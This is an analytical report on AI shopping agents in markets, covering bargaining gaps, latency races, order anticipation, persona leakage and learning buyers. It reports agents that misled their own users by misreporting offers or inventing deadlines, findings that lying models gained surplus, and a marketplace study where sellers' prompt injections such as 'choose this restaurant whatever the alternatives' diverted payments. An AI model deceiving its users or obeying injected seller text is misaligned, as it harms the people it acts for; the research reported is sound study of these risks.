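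Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, compared negotiations between people with negotiations between agents that people had instructed. Outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated, and the differences were associated with who had written the instructions. Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) quotes their term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own aims. If people differ in this ability, they won't all get the same prices even if they use the same model.

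Users can also help during the negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested eight models, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Agents that could consult a simulated user earned 13.7% more on average than agents with only a written description of the user's preferences. When the conversation took place only before the bargaining, the gain was 7%. There was no gain when the user only said things like "I'll leave it to you".

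However, agents that consulted their users misled or unfairly pressured them in 14.3% of the games, for example by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline. A user who approves each deal may therefore be relying on false information.

### A passing defect or a lasting advantage

Agents sometimes accept deals outside their limits, but this seems to be a temporary problem. Newer models rarely do it, and ordinary software can check a price against a budget before payment.

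The price gap is harder to judge, but there are good reasons to think it will shrink. Cheap models keep improving, and a small one already outbargains some larger ones. Extra software can also make up for a weaker model. In a 13-model tournament in *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) added tools that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round, which helped the weaker models a great deal and the best ones only slightly. More computing also doesn't always lead to a better price. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, negotiations got shorter but the split stayed about the same.

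However, a cheap agent may be far better than last year's and still lose to this year's seller algorithm. If users can't tell that they are overpaying, they have little reason to switch, and agent makers have little reason to offer the better model at a low price. *PieArena* also found that models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus, so a company that trains its agent to be honest may put its users at a small disadvantage.

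Sellers will not necessarily have the better agents. A large shop can spread the cost of testing and tuning over millions of sales, but so can the maker of a popular user agent over millions of purchases. Small shops and users on cheap plans seem more at risk of bad deals. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a baseline agent service and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also points out that agents could reduce the power that online platforms already hold over their users, so even unequal agents may leave many people better off.

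The evidence so far suggests that stronger agents have a lasting but modest price advantage where agents haggle, and that this advantage is only loosely related to what the model costs. Repeating the same negotiations with each new generation of models would test this better, provided the experimenter also updates the sellers' models. If next year's cheap agents beat this year's sellers but still do worse than expensive agents against next year's sellers, the advantage is lasting. If the gap between cheap and expensive agents shrinks even against the newest sellers, it came mostly from defects in early models.

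An agent's maker could run a field test by giving the better model to a random half of the users on its cheapest plan and comparing what the two halves pay for the same products. Random assignment matters because people who choose to pay for a premium agent probably also shop differently. Purchases from posted-price shops should be compared separately.

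## Checking whether the market rewards speed over price and quality

An agent can beat its rivals by bargaining better or by acting first. Speed often helps users because they wait less for a reply, but it does harm when a tiny lead decides who gains. Firms then spend money to be first, other traders eventually pay for it, and a seller who replies quickly can beat one with a better offer. Stock exchanges have had such races for about twenty years, and researchers have measured their cost.

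### How sniping works

Most exchanges run a continuous order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The exchange's computer updates it one message at a time, in order of arrival. A market maker's offer stays on the list until somebody accepts it or the market maker cancels it, so it can go out of date. Sniping means trading against an out-of-date price before its owner can change it. With a share worth $10.00, it works like this:

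1. A market maker offers to buy one share at $9.98 and to sell one at $10.02.
2. Public news raises the share's value to $10.10. Five trading firms, including the market maker, see the news at the same instant and have equally fast equipment.
3. The market maker sends a message cancelling its $10.02 offer. The other four firms send orders to buy at $10.02.
4. One of the five messages reaches the front of the queue, more or less by luck. One time in five it is the cancellation. Four times in five a rival pays $10.02 for a share worth $10.10, and the market maker loses 8 cents.

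None of the five firms knew anything that the others didn't. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) trace the problem to the exchange's rules. Because the exchange treats time as continuous and processes messages one at a time, one message always comes first, even when everyone reacts to the same news with the same technology. This creates a latency race, a contest to act first on the same public information.

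### What ordinary traders pay for the race

In the model of Budish and colleagues, the market maker recovers its losses from ordinary traders, who buy or sell for reasons of their own and aren't trying to be quick. Each of them pays the half-spread, the distance between the share's value and the market maker's quoted price.

Suppose four ordinary traders arrive each minute, each wanting one share, and news moves the value by 10 cents once a minute. Call the half-spread h, in cents. The market maker collects 4h a minute from ordinary traders. A successful sniper gains 10 − h, because the quoted price was already h away from the old value. In equilibrium the two amounts are equal:

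4h = 1 × (10 − h), so h = 2.

The market maker therefore quotes $9.98 and $10.02. When jumps vary in size, the right-hand side includes only jumps larger than h and uses their average excess over h.

The two sides must be equal because every fast firm can choose between making the market and sniping. With five firms, the market maker takes in 8 cents a minute and loses 8 cents in four races out of five, which leaves 1.6 cents on average. Each sniper wins 8 cents in one race out of five, which is also 1.6 cents on average. A wider half-spread would make market making pay better than sniping, so a rival would undercut it. If the half-spread were narrower, the market maker would switch to sniping.

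Neither the number of firms nor the cost of their equipment affects the half-spread. Firms keep joining the race until the 1.6 cents only just covers the cables, chips and engineers. If that equipment became half as expensive, ten firms would race instead of five, and ordinary traders would still pay 8 cents a minute. In *Viewpoint*, his slides for a talk, Budish (2023) states this as an identity in which the prize in the race equals the spending on speed, which equals the cost to investors.

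The model leaves out private information and the risk of holding shares, so without sniping, competition would push the half-spread to zero. The whole 2 cents therefore comes from the race. Sniping also makes market makers reluctant to offer large quantities. A second share offered at $10.02 would expose the market maker to another 8-cent loss but earn nothing extra from ordinary traders who want only one share.

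### The race between Chicago and New York

Budish and colleagues looked for this pattern in two products that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract traded in Chicago, and the other is a fund whose shares trade in New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over an hour, or even a minute, but hardly at all over a few thousandths of a second, because the price moves in one market while quotes in the other are still out of date. A fast trader can then buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one.

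The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. The typical profit per unit traded hardly changed.

Competition usually reduces profits because rivals offer customers better prices. A sniper instead takes a price already listed, so it only needs to get there first. The available profit depends on how far the price has jumped in the other city, so faster rivals shorten the opportunity without making it less valuable. The number of opportunities mostly followed market volatility.

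This explains why firms paid so much for small gains in speed. In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made it obsolete. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm invests because it would lose money to faster rivals if it didn't, although they would all be better off if none did.

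### Counting races in London

Data from one pair of products isn't enough to estimate how much sniping costs a whole market, and ordinary trading records don't help much because they show only the winner. If four firms try to buy at an out-of-date price and one succeeds, the order book doesn't record the other three attempts.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, got around this by using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to failed orders. Britain's financial regulator had obtained about 2.2 billion of these messages, covering the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

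They found 537 races per share per day for the hundred largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later and won only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% with the loosest definition of "the same time".

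The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth showed a loss one second later, so the prize is less certain than in the model. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against standing offers in races but had posted only 42% of those offers, so on balance they gained at the expense of slower participants.

Aquilina and colleagues put the cost to other traders at about 0.5 basis points, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that trading costs would be about 17% lower without such races. This is a prediction from their model, in which market makers quote narrower spreads when they no longer lose to snipers. They estimate that the races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race.

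A household saving for retirement would hardly notice 50 pence, but large investors who trade constantly would. The spending on speed is wasteful whoever bears it.

### Why spreads narrowed anyway

The evidence does not show that automation made share trading more expensive. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007) studied a change at the New York Stock Exchange in early 2003. Until then, floor staff sent out the best current prices by hand. The exchange replaced this with automatic updates, which gave trading programs quicker feedback. It made the change for different shares at different times, so Hendershott and colleagues could separate its effect from other trends.

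Spreads narrowed for large companies' shares, mainly because market makers lost less to traders who were better informed or faster. Small companies' shares showed no significant effect, though the test was weaker for them. Market makers also earned more per trade after the change, so they kept part of the saving. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that good algorithms were scarce at first and faced little competition.

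These results are compatible with the cost of sniping. In the worked example, a market maker who could always cancel in time would lose nothing to snipers, and competition would drive the half-spread down from 2 cents towards zero. Once the snipers caught up, the half-spread would return to 2 cents. Automation therefore reduces trading costs when it helps market makers keep their prices up to date, but helps much less when everyone gets faster together. *Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2014) finds that speeding up the exchange itself can widen the spread, because market makers' quotes then meet fast speculators more often and ordinary traders less often.

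The studies also make different comparisons. Hendershott and colleagues compare more automation with less, while Aquilina and colleagues compare an automated market with the same market minus its races. The latter note that electronic trading has clearly reduced costs overall, and that most of the reduction seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. An automated market can therefore be much cheaper than the one it replaced even if its races still waste money.

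### A market where the first reply wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of speed advantage in a simulated market that Microsoft built, where language models acted for customers and businesses. A user agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, all invented for the experiment.

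Each customer wanted between one and three items, plus one or two features that an agent might have to ask about. One wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. An order that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the flautas cost $11 on average, paying $10 at the right restaurant left the customer $12 better off, and paying $10 at one without live music left her $10 worse off. Bansal and colleagues added up these gains and losses across customers, leaving out the businesses' profits.

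#### Good search and ordinary search

The agents did best when the marketplace gave them the three businesses that most closely matched the request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came close to the highest possible total. They did better than a random choice among businesses with every item and feature the customer wanted, so they were also finding good prices.

With ordinary search, agents wrote their own queries and got back pages of ten businesses matched on menu items. Results were worse, but the agents built on leading commercial models still beat a rule that bought from the cheapest business with the right items and ignored other features, so asking questions evidently helped. Results fell further for the smaller open models, and one of them, Qwen3-14B, sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much.

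When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, users' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have lowered its result.) Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better purchases.

#### False claims and hidden instructions

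Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, made up customer reviews, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent, such as "choose this restaurant whatever the alternatives."

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, although an aggressive prompt injection had some success against Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. These weaker models were also misled by ordinary false advertising. A dishonest seller can therefore beat a better offer through speed or manipulation, and a user's protection depends a good deal on her agent's model.

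#### First-proposal bias

The leading models strongly favored whichever proposal arrived first, while the order of businesses in the search results made little difference. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. The advantage was smallest, at 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some tests.

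Bansal and colleagues call this an advantage of response speed over quality, but the ratio measures only the order of arrival. If three offers are equally good, a user loses nothing when her agent takes the first. The losses with longer lists are better evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor offer from one that replies early. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it from other causes, such as an agent losing track of a long conversation.

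A more direct test would make the later offer, say, 5%, 10% or 20% cheaper and find the discount at which agents start to choose it. That discount would measure the bias in money and show whether agents are ignoring later offers or just using speed to break ties.

The newest models in the experiment date from autumn 2025, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to the agents people use in December 2026 without a new test. Agents exceed their budgets much less often than they did a few generations ago, and first-proposal bias may have faded in the same way. But the bias appeared in every model tested, large and small, and Bansal and colleagues think it may reflect a deeper weakness in how language models handle choices that arrive one after another. Microsoft has published the marketplace software, so an agent's maker can rerun the experiment on a new model.

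### High-frequency negotiation

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect speed to matter in bargaining too. They predict that once most people have an assistant that can bargain for them, assistants will negotiate ever faster and more often to get their users the best deals. They call this "high-frequency negotiation", after high-frequency trading, and think it may become as important to society as that trading is today.

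They see this as only partly wasteful, since more rounds of negotiation may help agents discover what each user cares about and reach agreements that suit everyone better. Their main worry is inequality. If better agents get better deals, their users' advantage adds up as the number of deals grows. Anthropic's Project Deal estimated that a stronger model saved buyers $2.45 per purchase. Over 200 purchases a year, that would be $490.

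The analogy with exchanges is loose. Sniping requires a standing offer that anyone can accept, and news that makes the offer out of date. In private haggling the shop can refuse, so an agent can't force a deal just by getting through 50 rounds in a second. Speed becomes valuable if a shop makes the same binding offer to many agents and the first to accept gets it, or if agents stop waiting and settle with whoever answers first. Otherwise, the advantage that Tomašev and colleagues describe comes from skill and repetition, and would remain even if every message took ten seconds to arrive.

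### Races with different causes and cures

Sniping and first-proposal bias both reward the fastest, but for different reasons. On an exchange, the rules give the trade to whoever arrives first. A market maker who waits loses more money, so no single participant can end the race. In Magentic Marketplace, the race existed because agents didn't wait for better proposals, even though the rules allowed them to wait.

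Suppose three shops sell the same running shoes, which cost each shop $80 and are worth $120 to the user. The first shop replies after one second and asks $110, the second after three seconds and asks $95, and the third after five seconds and asks $90. An agent that accepts the earliest offer gets its user $10 of the $40 surplus, while one that waits five seconds and accepts the lowest gets her $30. The agent's maker can fix this without anyone else's cooperation, for instance by having the agent collect several offers or wait until a set time before it pays.

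If many agents fail to wait, sellers will adapt. The fastest shop has no reason to charge $110 when it can charge $119, and the slower shops gain more from a quicker reply than from a lower price. Bansal and colleagues warn of this sort of arms race, but their experiment didn't test it because neither side could learn from earlier sales.

If the market's rules create the race, the rules need to change, for example by collecting orders over a short interval and clearing them together, or by adding a small delay. These measures would work poorly if the problem is an impatient agent. If the marketplace held back all replies for a tenth of a second, the shop that answers after one second would still win. A more patient agent doesn't help when the rules create the race, because the item will be gone.

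### Where shops already have true races

In most online purchases, buyers don't have to race each other. If a shop has plenty of shoes in stock at $90, the thousandth buyer pays the same as the first, and an agent can take an hour to compare offers.

Buyers race when a shop has fewer items than people want at the posted price and sells them in order of arrival. This happens with concert tickets, limited-edition trainers, new games consoles and popular delivery slots. Suppose an organiser sells 1,000 tickets at $60 that people would readily buy for $150. Whoever gets a ticket gains $90, which adds up to $90,000 across all the tickets, and resellers will spend part of that on faster software. If every fan had an equally fast agent, there would still be only 1,000 tickets, so fans would be back to relying on luck and would also have to pay for the agents.

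Tomašev and colleagues consider a milder case, in which two agents want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The agents could bid for it instead of racing, and the one that gives way could receive compensation. The accommodation would then go to the user who cares about it more, provided the bids reflect how much the users care and not just how much money they have.

The closest equivalent to sniping in ordinary shops is exploiting pricing mistakes and outdated coupons. A program that checks thousands of pages can order a $900 laptop mistakenly listed at $90 before the shop corrects the price. The damage is usually easier to contain than on an exchange, because a shop can limit the quantity per customer and may be able to cancel the order before it ships. But the chances for such mistakes will increase as seller algorithms change prices more often and more agents watch them.

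To test whether a market rewards speed over price and quality, an operator can delay the replies of randomly chosen sellers by a few seconds, in a category with ample stock. If those sellers lose many sales even when they have the best offer, the agents aren't waiting to compare offers. For scarce goods, the operator needs the sort of record that Aquilina and colleagues used, with the precise time of every attempt to buy, including failed ones. A list of completed sales might show that 1,000 tickets sold within a minute, but not how many people tried to buy one or how much earlier the winners' attempts arrived.

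## Checking whether agents give away what their users will do next

An agent's speed and skill at haggling matter less against a seller that already knows what the buyer will do. If a shop can tell that a user needs shoes by Friday and would pay up to $120, it can ask $119.

Order anticipation means predicting another party's upcoming trades and trading or pricing ahead of them. For example, a trader might work out that a pension fund is halfway through buying a million shares, and buy some first. This differs from ordinary forecasting, where a trader might buy heating oil because they expect a cold winter to raise its price. Illegal front-running is narrower than order anticipation: a broker trades ahead of an order that its own client has entrusted to it. Working out the same order from public prices breaks no such trust and is generally legal, but it can cost the fund just as much.

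### Trading ahead of someone who has to sell

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models what happens when other traders know that somebody must sell. In its numerical example, two large traders each hold 8 units of an asset, and neither can hold more than 10. The price is $116, and it moves by $1 for every unit they buy or sell. One trader gets into financial trouble and has to sell everything, and the other knows this.

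Suppose the healthy trader waits. The price falls from $116 to $108 during the sale, so the troubled trader gets $112 on average, or $896 in all. The healthy trader then buys 2 units and the price ends at $110.

The healthy trader does better by selling its own 8 units at the same time as the troubled trader. The price now falls to $100, and the troubled trader gets only $864. The healthy trader sells at $108 on average, then buys 10 units at $105 on average while the price recovers to $110. It ends up with the same 10 units as before and an extra $32, which is what the troubled trader lost.

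The profit comes entirely from the other party's effect on the price. If nobody had to sell, the healthy trader would sell 8 units as the price fell, buy them back as it rose, and earn nothing. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this to distinguish predatory trading from price manipulation.

Competition weakens the predators, because each switches from selling to buying sooner to get ahead of the others. In a second example, a third of the traders are in trouble. With two predators, the price drops $3.33 below its final level before recovering. With 18 predators and the same total holdings, it drops only about 26 cents below. If the healthy traders have enough unused capacity, they compete to buy from the start instead of selling, which helps the troubled trader.

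### What it costs large investors

A big fund usually tries to hide its trading by splitting its order into many small ones. Hirschey (2020), in *Do high-frequency traders anticipate buying and selling pressure?*, found that fast trading firms connect these orders to some extent. These firms bought and sold before other investors did, especially when those investors had trouble disguising their orders, and some firms were consistently better at anticipating trades than others.

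*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (Van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) followed 5,136 large orders that four institutions placed in Swedish shares between 2011 and 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million and was filled in 156 trades over about four hours. At first, ten large high-frequency firms mostly took the other side, selling when the institution bought. If the order was still going after about seven hours, they switched to buying alongside it. They did this mainly with orders that turned out to be well informed, where the price stayed up afterwards.

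When the fast firms' trading alongside an order was one standard deviation heavier, the institution's costs were $4,480 higher, or about 0.2% of an average order. The fast firms' gross profit was only $850 higher. Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that the fast firms caused the extra cost. An order that moves the price a lot is easier to notice, so $4,480 is probably too high an estimate of their effect. Van Kervel and Menkveld also point out that the fast firms may lose money on the early trades that help them discover big orders, in which case small investors would gain part of what large ones lose.

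A rule change in Canada gives better evidence of cause and effect. In April 2012, the market regulator began charging traders for every message they sent, which made it expensive to keep adjusting quotes. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) measured the effect using about 1.2 million institutional trades. High-frequency firms sent about 20% fewer messages. The part of trading costs that grows with order size fell by about 15%, and by about 28% for institutions whose earlier trades had been the most profitable. But the fixed part rose by about 3 cents per $100 because market makers widened their spreads. As a result, orders above roughly $2 million became cheaper to trade, while smaller ones became more expensive.

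Order anticipation seems to raise costs for large, informed investors, while the same fast firms make small trades cheaper. Korajczyk and Murphy could predict large institutional trades from past returns and imbalances between buying and selling, which anyone in the market can see, so anticipation doesn't require a leak in the usual sense. It doesn't depend on microseconds either, and slowing the exchange slightly would do little to hinder a firm that takes seven hours to notice an order.

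### When it pays to announce a trade

Some investors announce their trades in advance and do reasonably well. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016), in *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades*, studied a large fund that holds crude-oil futures. These contracts expire, so the fund has to sell the old ones and buy ones that expire later, on dates known in advance. Traders who want to exploit the fund therefore know when it will trade and what it will buy and sell.

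Yet on those dates spreads were narrower, traders offered larger quantities, and more accounts competed to take the other side. Bessembinder and colleagues found no systematic predation. They estimated that the trades still cost an average of 3% a year because of their size.

Their model explains why the outcome differs from Brunnermeier and Pedersen's. If the price recovers quickly after each trade, even a single strategic trader leaves the seller better off, and more competition always helps. I would add that the fund's announcement contains no information about what oil is worth, so market makers can sell to the fund without fearing that it knows something they don't, whereas they have good reason to back away from an order based on private research.

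Information about a coming trade is therefore most harmful when few parties have it, when they have little spare capacity, and when prices recover slowly. It can be useful when many rivals learn it at the same time. For example, a user who needs a hotel room on Friday may do well to have her agent tell forty hotels, since each knows that the others can undercut it. If only one hotel has a room left, telling it is a bad idea because it has no rival to undercut it.

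### How a stated tolerance becomes the price

A sandwich trade on a blockchain shows most clearly what can happen when someone else sees a buyer's limit. Many blockchain traders buy from a pool, a program that holds two assets and sets the price by formula. In a constant-product pool, the product of the two quantities stays the same after every trade, apart from fees. Other traders can often see an order before it goes through, and whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides their sequence. Aldridge calls the profit from controlling that sequence an institutionalised form of front-running.

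Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $10,000, whose product is 10,000,000, and charges no fees. A user wants to spend $1,000. That would raise the pool's dollars to $11,000 and lower its tokens to 909.09, so she expects 90.91 tokens at $11 each. Prices may move before her order goes through, so she sets a tolerance of 5% and will accept as few as 86.36 tokens.

A front-runner who sees the order buys first, by just enough to leave her with that minimum. If it puts in d dollars, she receives

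10,000,000 × 1,000 / ((10,000 + d)(11,000 + d)) tokens,

which equals 86.36 when d is about $272.16. The front-runner sells again straight after her purchase.

| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000.00 | 1,000.00 |
| Front-runner buys 26.50 tokens for $272.16 | 10,272.16 | 973.50 |
| User buys 86.36 tokens for $1,000 | 11,272.16 | 887.14 |
| Front-runner sells 26.50 tokens for $326.89 | 10,945.27 | 913.64 |

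The front-runner gains $54.73 and takes almost no risk if it controls the order of the trades. The user pays $11.58 per token, the worst price she had said she would accept. Without her purchase in the middle, the front-runner would have got back exactly what it put in. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) derives a similar result for a model of such pools. In that model, a trader's own effect on the price cancels out over a round trip, and only trading ahead of predictable orders is profitable.

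With a tolerance of 1%, the front-runner could put in only about $53 and would gain about $11. But the purchase would fail whenever the price rose by more than 1% for some other reason. The user has to choose between overpaying and missing the trade, and she faces that choice only because others can see her limit and act before her.

These losses are fairly easy to measure, because a blockchain keeps a public record of the trades and their order. Anyone can recompute what the user would have received without the two surrounding trades. But a shopper whose agent received a worse offer has no record of the offer she would otherwise have had.

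### What an agent tells a shop

A shop sets the price itself, so it doesn't need to trade ahead of the user. It can use information about how much she would pay and how easily she could buy elsewhere.

A budget almost directly reveals the most a user will pay. Zhu and colleagues found that some older agents stated the budget when a seller asked. A deadline mostly reveals how limited the user's alternatives are, because it rules out slower shops and waiting for a sale. Repeated queries about the same shoe suggest that the agent has found nothing better elsewhere, although they may only mean that it checks prices every hour. A persona, the description of the user that an agent works from, can reveal both what the user will pay and what alternatives they have.

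Suppose shoes cost a shop $80, and it knows only that users' values for them are spread evenly between $80 and $160. Its most profitable price is $120. Half the users buy, and they keep a third of the surplus from those sales. If the shop knew each user's value exactly, it would sell to everyone and leave them almost none of the surplus. The total surplus would rise by a third. Users who value the shoes at less than $120 would lose nothing, since they wouldn't have bought at the posted price.

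Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how much a buyer agent's persona reveals about what its user would pay. The buyer agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller agent, which had five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer agent had a description of its user but no dollar figure. One user was a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and another was an audiophile with an expensive home system. Alavi and Nozari assigned each of the six descriptions a maximum that such a person would pay, from $50 to $500. In the other half, the buyer agent had one of those amounts as its budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the buyer's maximum. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role.

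| What the buyer agent worked from | Rise in the estimate per extra dollar of target |
|---|---|
| Persona | $1.00 |
| Persona, with identifying details cut from the conversation afterwards | $0.93 |
| Persona written without any financial words | $0.85 |
| Secret budget | $0.21 |

With personas, the average estimate rose from $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile. With secret budgets, it rose only from $111 to $222 over the same range.

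For the second row of the table, Alavi and Nozari had a model delete occupations, hobbies, possessions and remarks about money from the conversations, and the estimates hardly changed. The student's agent still hesitated over a $40 difference between two product models. The audiophile's agent still asked about technical details and didn't object to a price of $399.99. They call this "role coherence", meaning that an agent that represents its user faithfully also shops like her, and so reveals what she would pay.

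The experiment shows that the conversations contain this information, but probably overstates how well a shop could infer what real people would pay. The researchers set the targets using their own judgement of what each type of person would pay. The same model acted out the persona and interpreted it, so both sides shared the same stereotypes. A shop might badly misjudge a real student who would happily spend $300 on headphones. Even in this favourable setting, only 58% of the individual estimates came within 25% of the target. The experiment also did not compare agents with human shoppers, who reveal a good deal through behaviour such as lingering over the cheapest pair.

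Alavi and Nozari's results don't establish their conclusion that instructions to the agent can't prevent this kind of leak, because they never told an agent with a persona to hide its user's attitude to price, or to ask the same questions whatever the user was like. Cutting words from a finished conversation doesn't show what would happen if the agent shopped differently. The agents with secret budgets had a confidentiality instruction but no persona, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction.

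Nobody in the experiment paid more because of what their agent revealed. The seller could offer a discount of up to 10% but had no instructions to estimate the buyer's maximum or set a price based on it. A separate test is needed to find out whether real shops do this.

### A test for leaks

The basic idea is to change one private fact about the user, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the offers move. To test whether a budget leaks, for example:

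1. Set up pairs of user agents with the same model, instructions, account history and delivery address. Tell one that its user's maximum is $120 and the other that it is $200.
2. Send both to the same shop at the same time, in fresh sessions, to ask about the same shoe. Prices change over the day, so a gap of several hours would spoil the comparison.
3. Record the full offer before either agent buys: the price, coupons, delivery charge, and which other products the shop shows.
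4. Run other pairs in which both agents have the same budget. Their offers will differ a little by chance, and this shows by how much.

Suppose the average offers across 200 pairs are $96 and $104. The shop takes $8 of the extra $80, or 10 cents per dollar. If the differences between identical pairs have a standard deviation of $12, the average difference over 200 pairs is accurate to within about $1.70, so an $8 gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

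Comparing final purchases would be misleading, because an agent with $200 to spend may choose a better shoe. A shop may also be helping people with larger budgets by showing them more expensive shoes, but charging them more for the same shoe is much harder to defend. In a test of deadlines, both agents should ask for the same delivery date, but only one should know that its user could wait. If they ask for different dates, the offers may differ because faster delivery costs more.

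The agent's maker should also run Alavi and Nozari's test on the same conversations, by having another model guess the private fact. If the model guesses well but the shop's offers don't change, the agent is leaking information that the shop isn't using. Users haven't lost anything yet, but the shop could start using the information at any time, so the maker should repeat the test after each change to its own model and at regular intervals in between.

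### What protection costs

The easiest protection is for the agent to tell sellers what the user needs but keep her limits private. A shoe shop needs to know her size, for example, but usually not her budget. When a shop lists all its products and prices, the agent can download the list and filter it by budget itself, without making the match any worse. This works less well for a kitchen or a holiday, where the seller has to know roughly what the user can spend before it can propose anything sensible.

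Alavi and Nozari propose three further protections, none of which they tested. In one, an intermediary would rewrite the user's description as a generic request before any seller-facing agent sees it. For example, it could replace "consultant who wears glasses and flies every Monday" with "noise-cancelling headphones", but the seller then wouldn't know to avoid a pair that presses on the glasses. In another, the agent would present a different persona in each session, but the seller would then recommend products that suit the persona instead of the user, and couldn't learn from what the user liked in earlier sessions.

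Their last proposal is to pool many users' requests so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. This keeps more of the detail that a good recommendation needs, but users would lose offers based on their purchase history. Pooling also seems the weakest defence against a high price, because a shop doesn't need the user's name to charge her more if it can infer her willingness to pay from the conversation and set the price on the spot. Pooling would need a common price for the group, or offers that the shop fixes before the conversation starts. Market rules such as sealed or batched orders can also hide a buyer's intentions, but an agent can't introduce them alone.

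An agent's maker can compare these costs with the result of the leakage test. If hiding the persona saves the user $8 but leads to shoes worth $15 less to her, she is better off letting the agent share it. The agent can keep nearly all of the description private when buying a standard product that many shops sell, because the description adds little. If the product has to fit the user closely, the agent can describe her needs to several sellers at once and let them compete on price.

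## Testing whether an agent that learns can be exploited

An agent that chooses its actions based on what has worked before can be predictable even if it keeps its user's budget secret. A seller that understands how the agent learns can offer it bargains early so that it overpays later. The seller doesn't need to know what any particular purchase is worth to the user.

### What low regret promises

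Researchers often judge a learning program by its regret: the gap between what it earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned at the same prices. If r(i, t) is the gain from action i in round t, and a(t) is the action the program took, then over T rounds

Regret = max over i of Σ r(i, t) − Σ r(a(t), t).

Suppose an agent buys coffee every week for 100 weeks and gains its user $300. If buying from the same shop every time would have gained her $340, the agent's regret is $40, or 40 cents a week. An agent is "no-regret" if its expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. When the user's value for the item varies, regret is measured against the best fixed action for each value.

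The no-regret guarantee holds whatever prices sellers choose, and it sometimes protects the user. If a rival shop always sells the coffee for $10, a no-regret agent will in the long run do at least about as well as if it bought there every week.

But if only one seller has the product, the fixed alternative may be to buy nothing, which gains the user nothing. An agent that gains the user nothing would then have no regret. The formula also takes the prices as given, although the seller might have charged less if the agent had behaved differently.

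Many standard no-regret programs are also "mean-based", meaning they favour whichever action would have earned the most so far. Let σ(i, t) be the total that action i would have earned up to round t of T. A program is mean-based with tolerance γ if it chooses action i with probability at most γ whenever σ(i, t) is more than γT below the total for some other action. The tolerance must shrink towards zero as T grows. Multiplicative Weights, EXP3 and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, all widely used, are mean-based. They give old results as much weight as recent ones, so a long run of bargains can outweigh a lot of later overcharging.

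### How early bargains pay for later overcharging

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed how much a seller can gain by exploiting a buyer that learns. It cites earlier research which found that advertisers' bidding on Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning. In the paper's model, one seller offers one item in every round, and the buyer's value for it is drawn afresh each time. The seller knows how likely each value is but not which one was drawn.

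In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds on average, 1/2 in a quarter, and 1 in a quarter. At a fixed price of 1/4 the item always sells, at 1/2 it sells half the time, and at 1 it sells a quarter of the time, so each price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round. The item costs the seller nothing, so the most that anyone could gain per round, on average, is the buyer's average value of 1/2.

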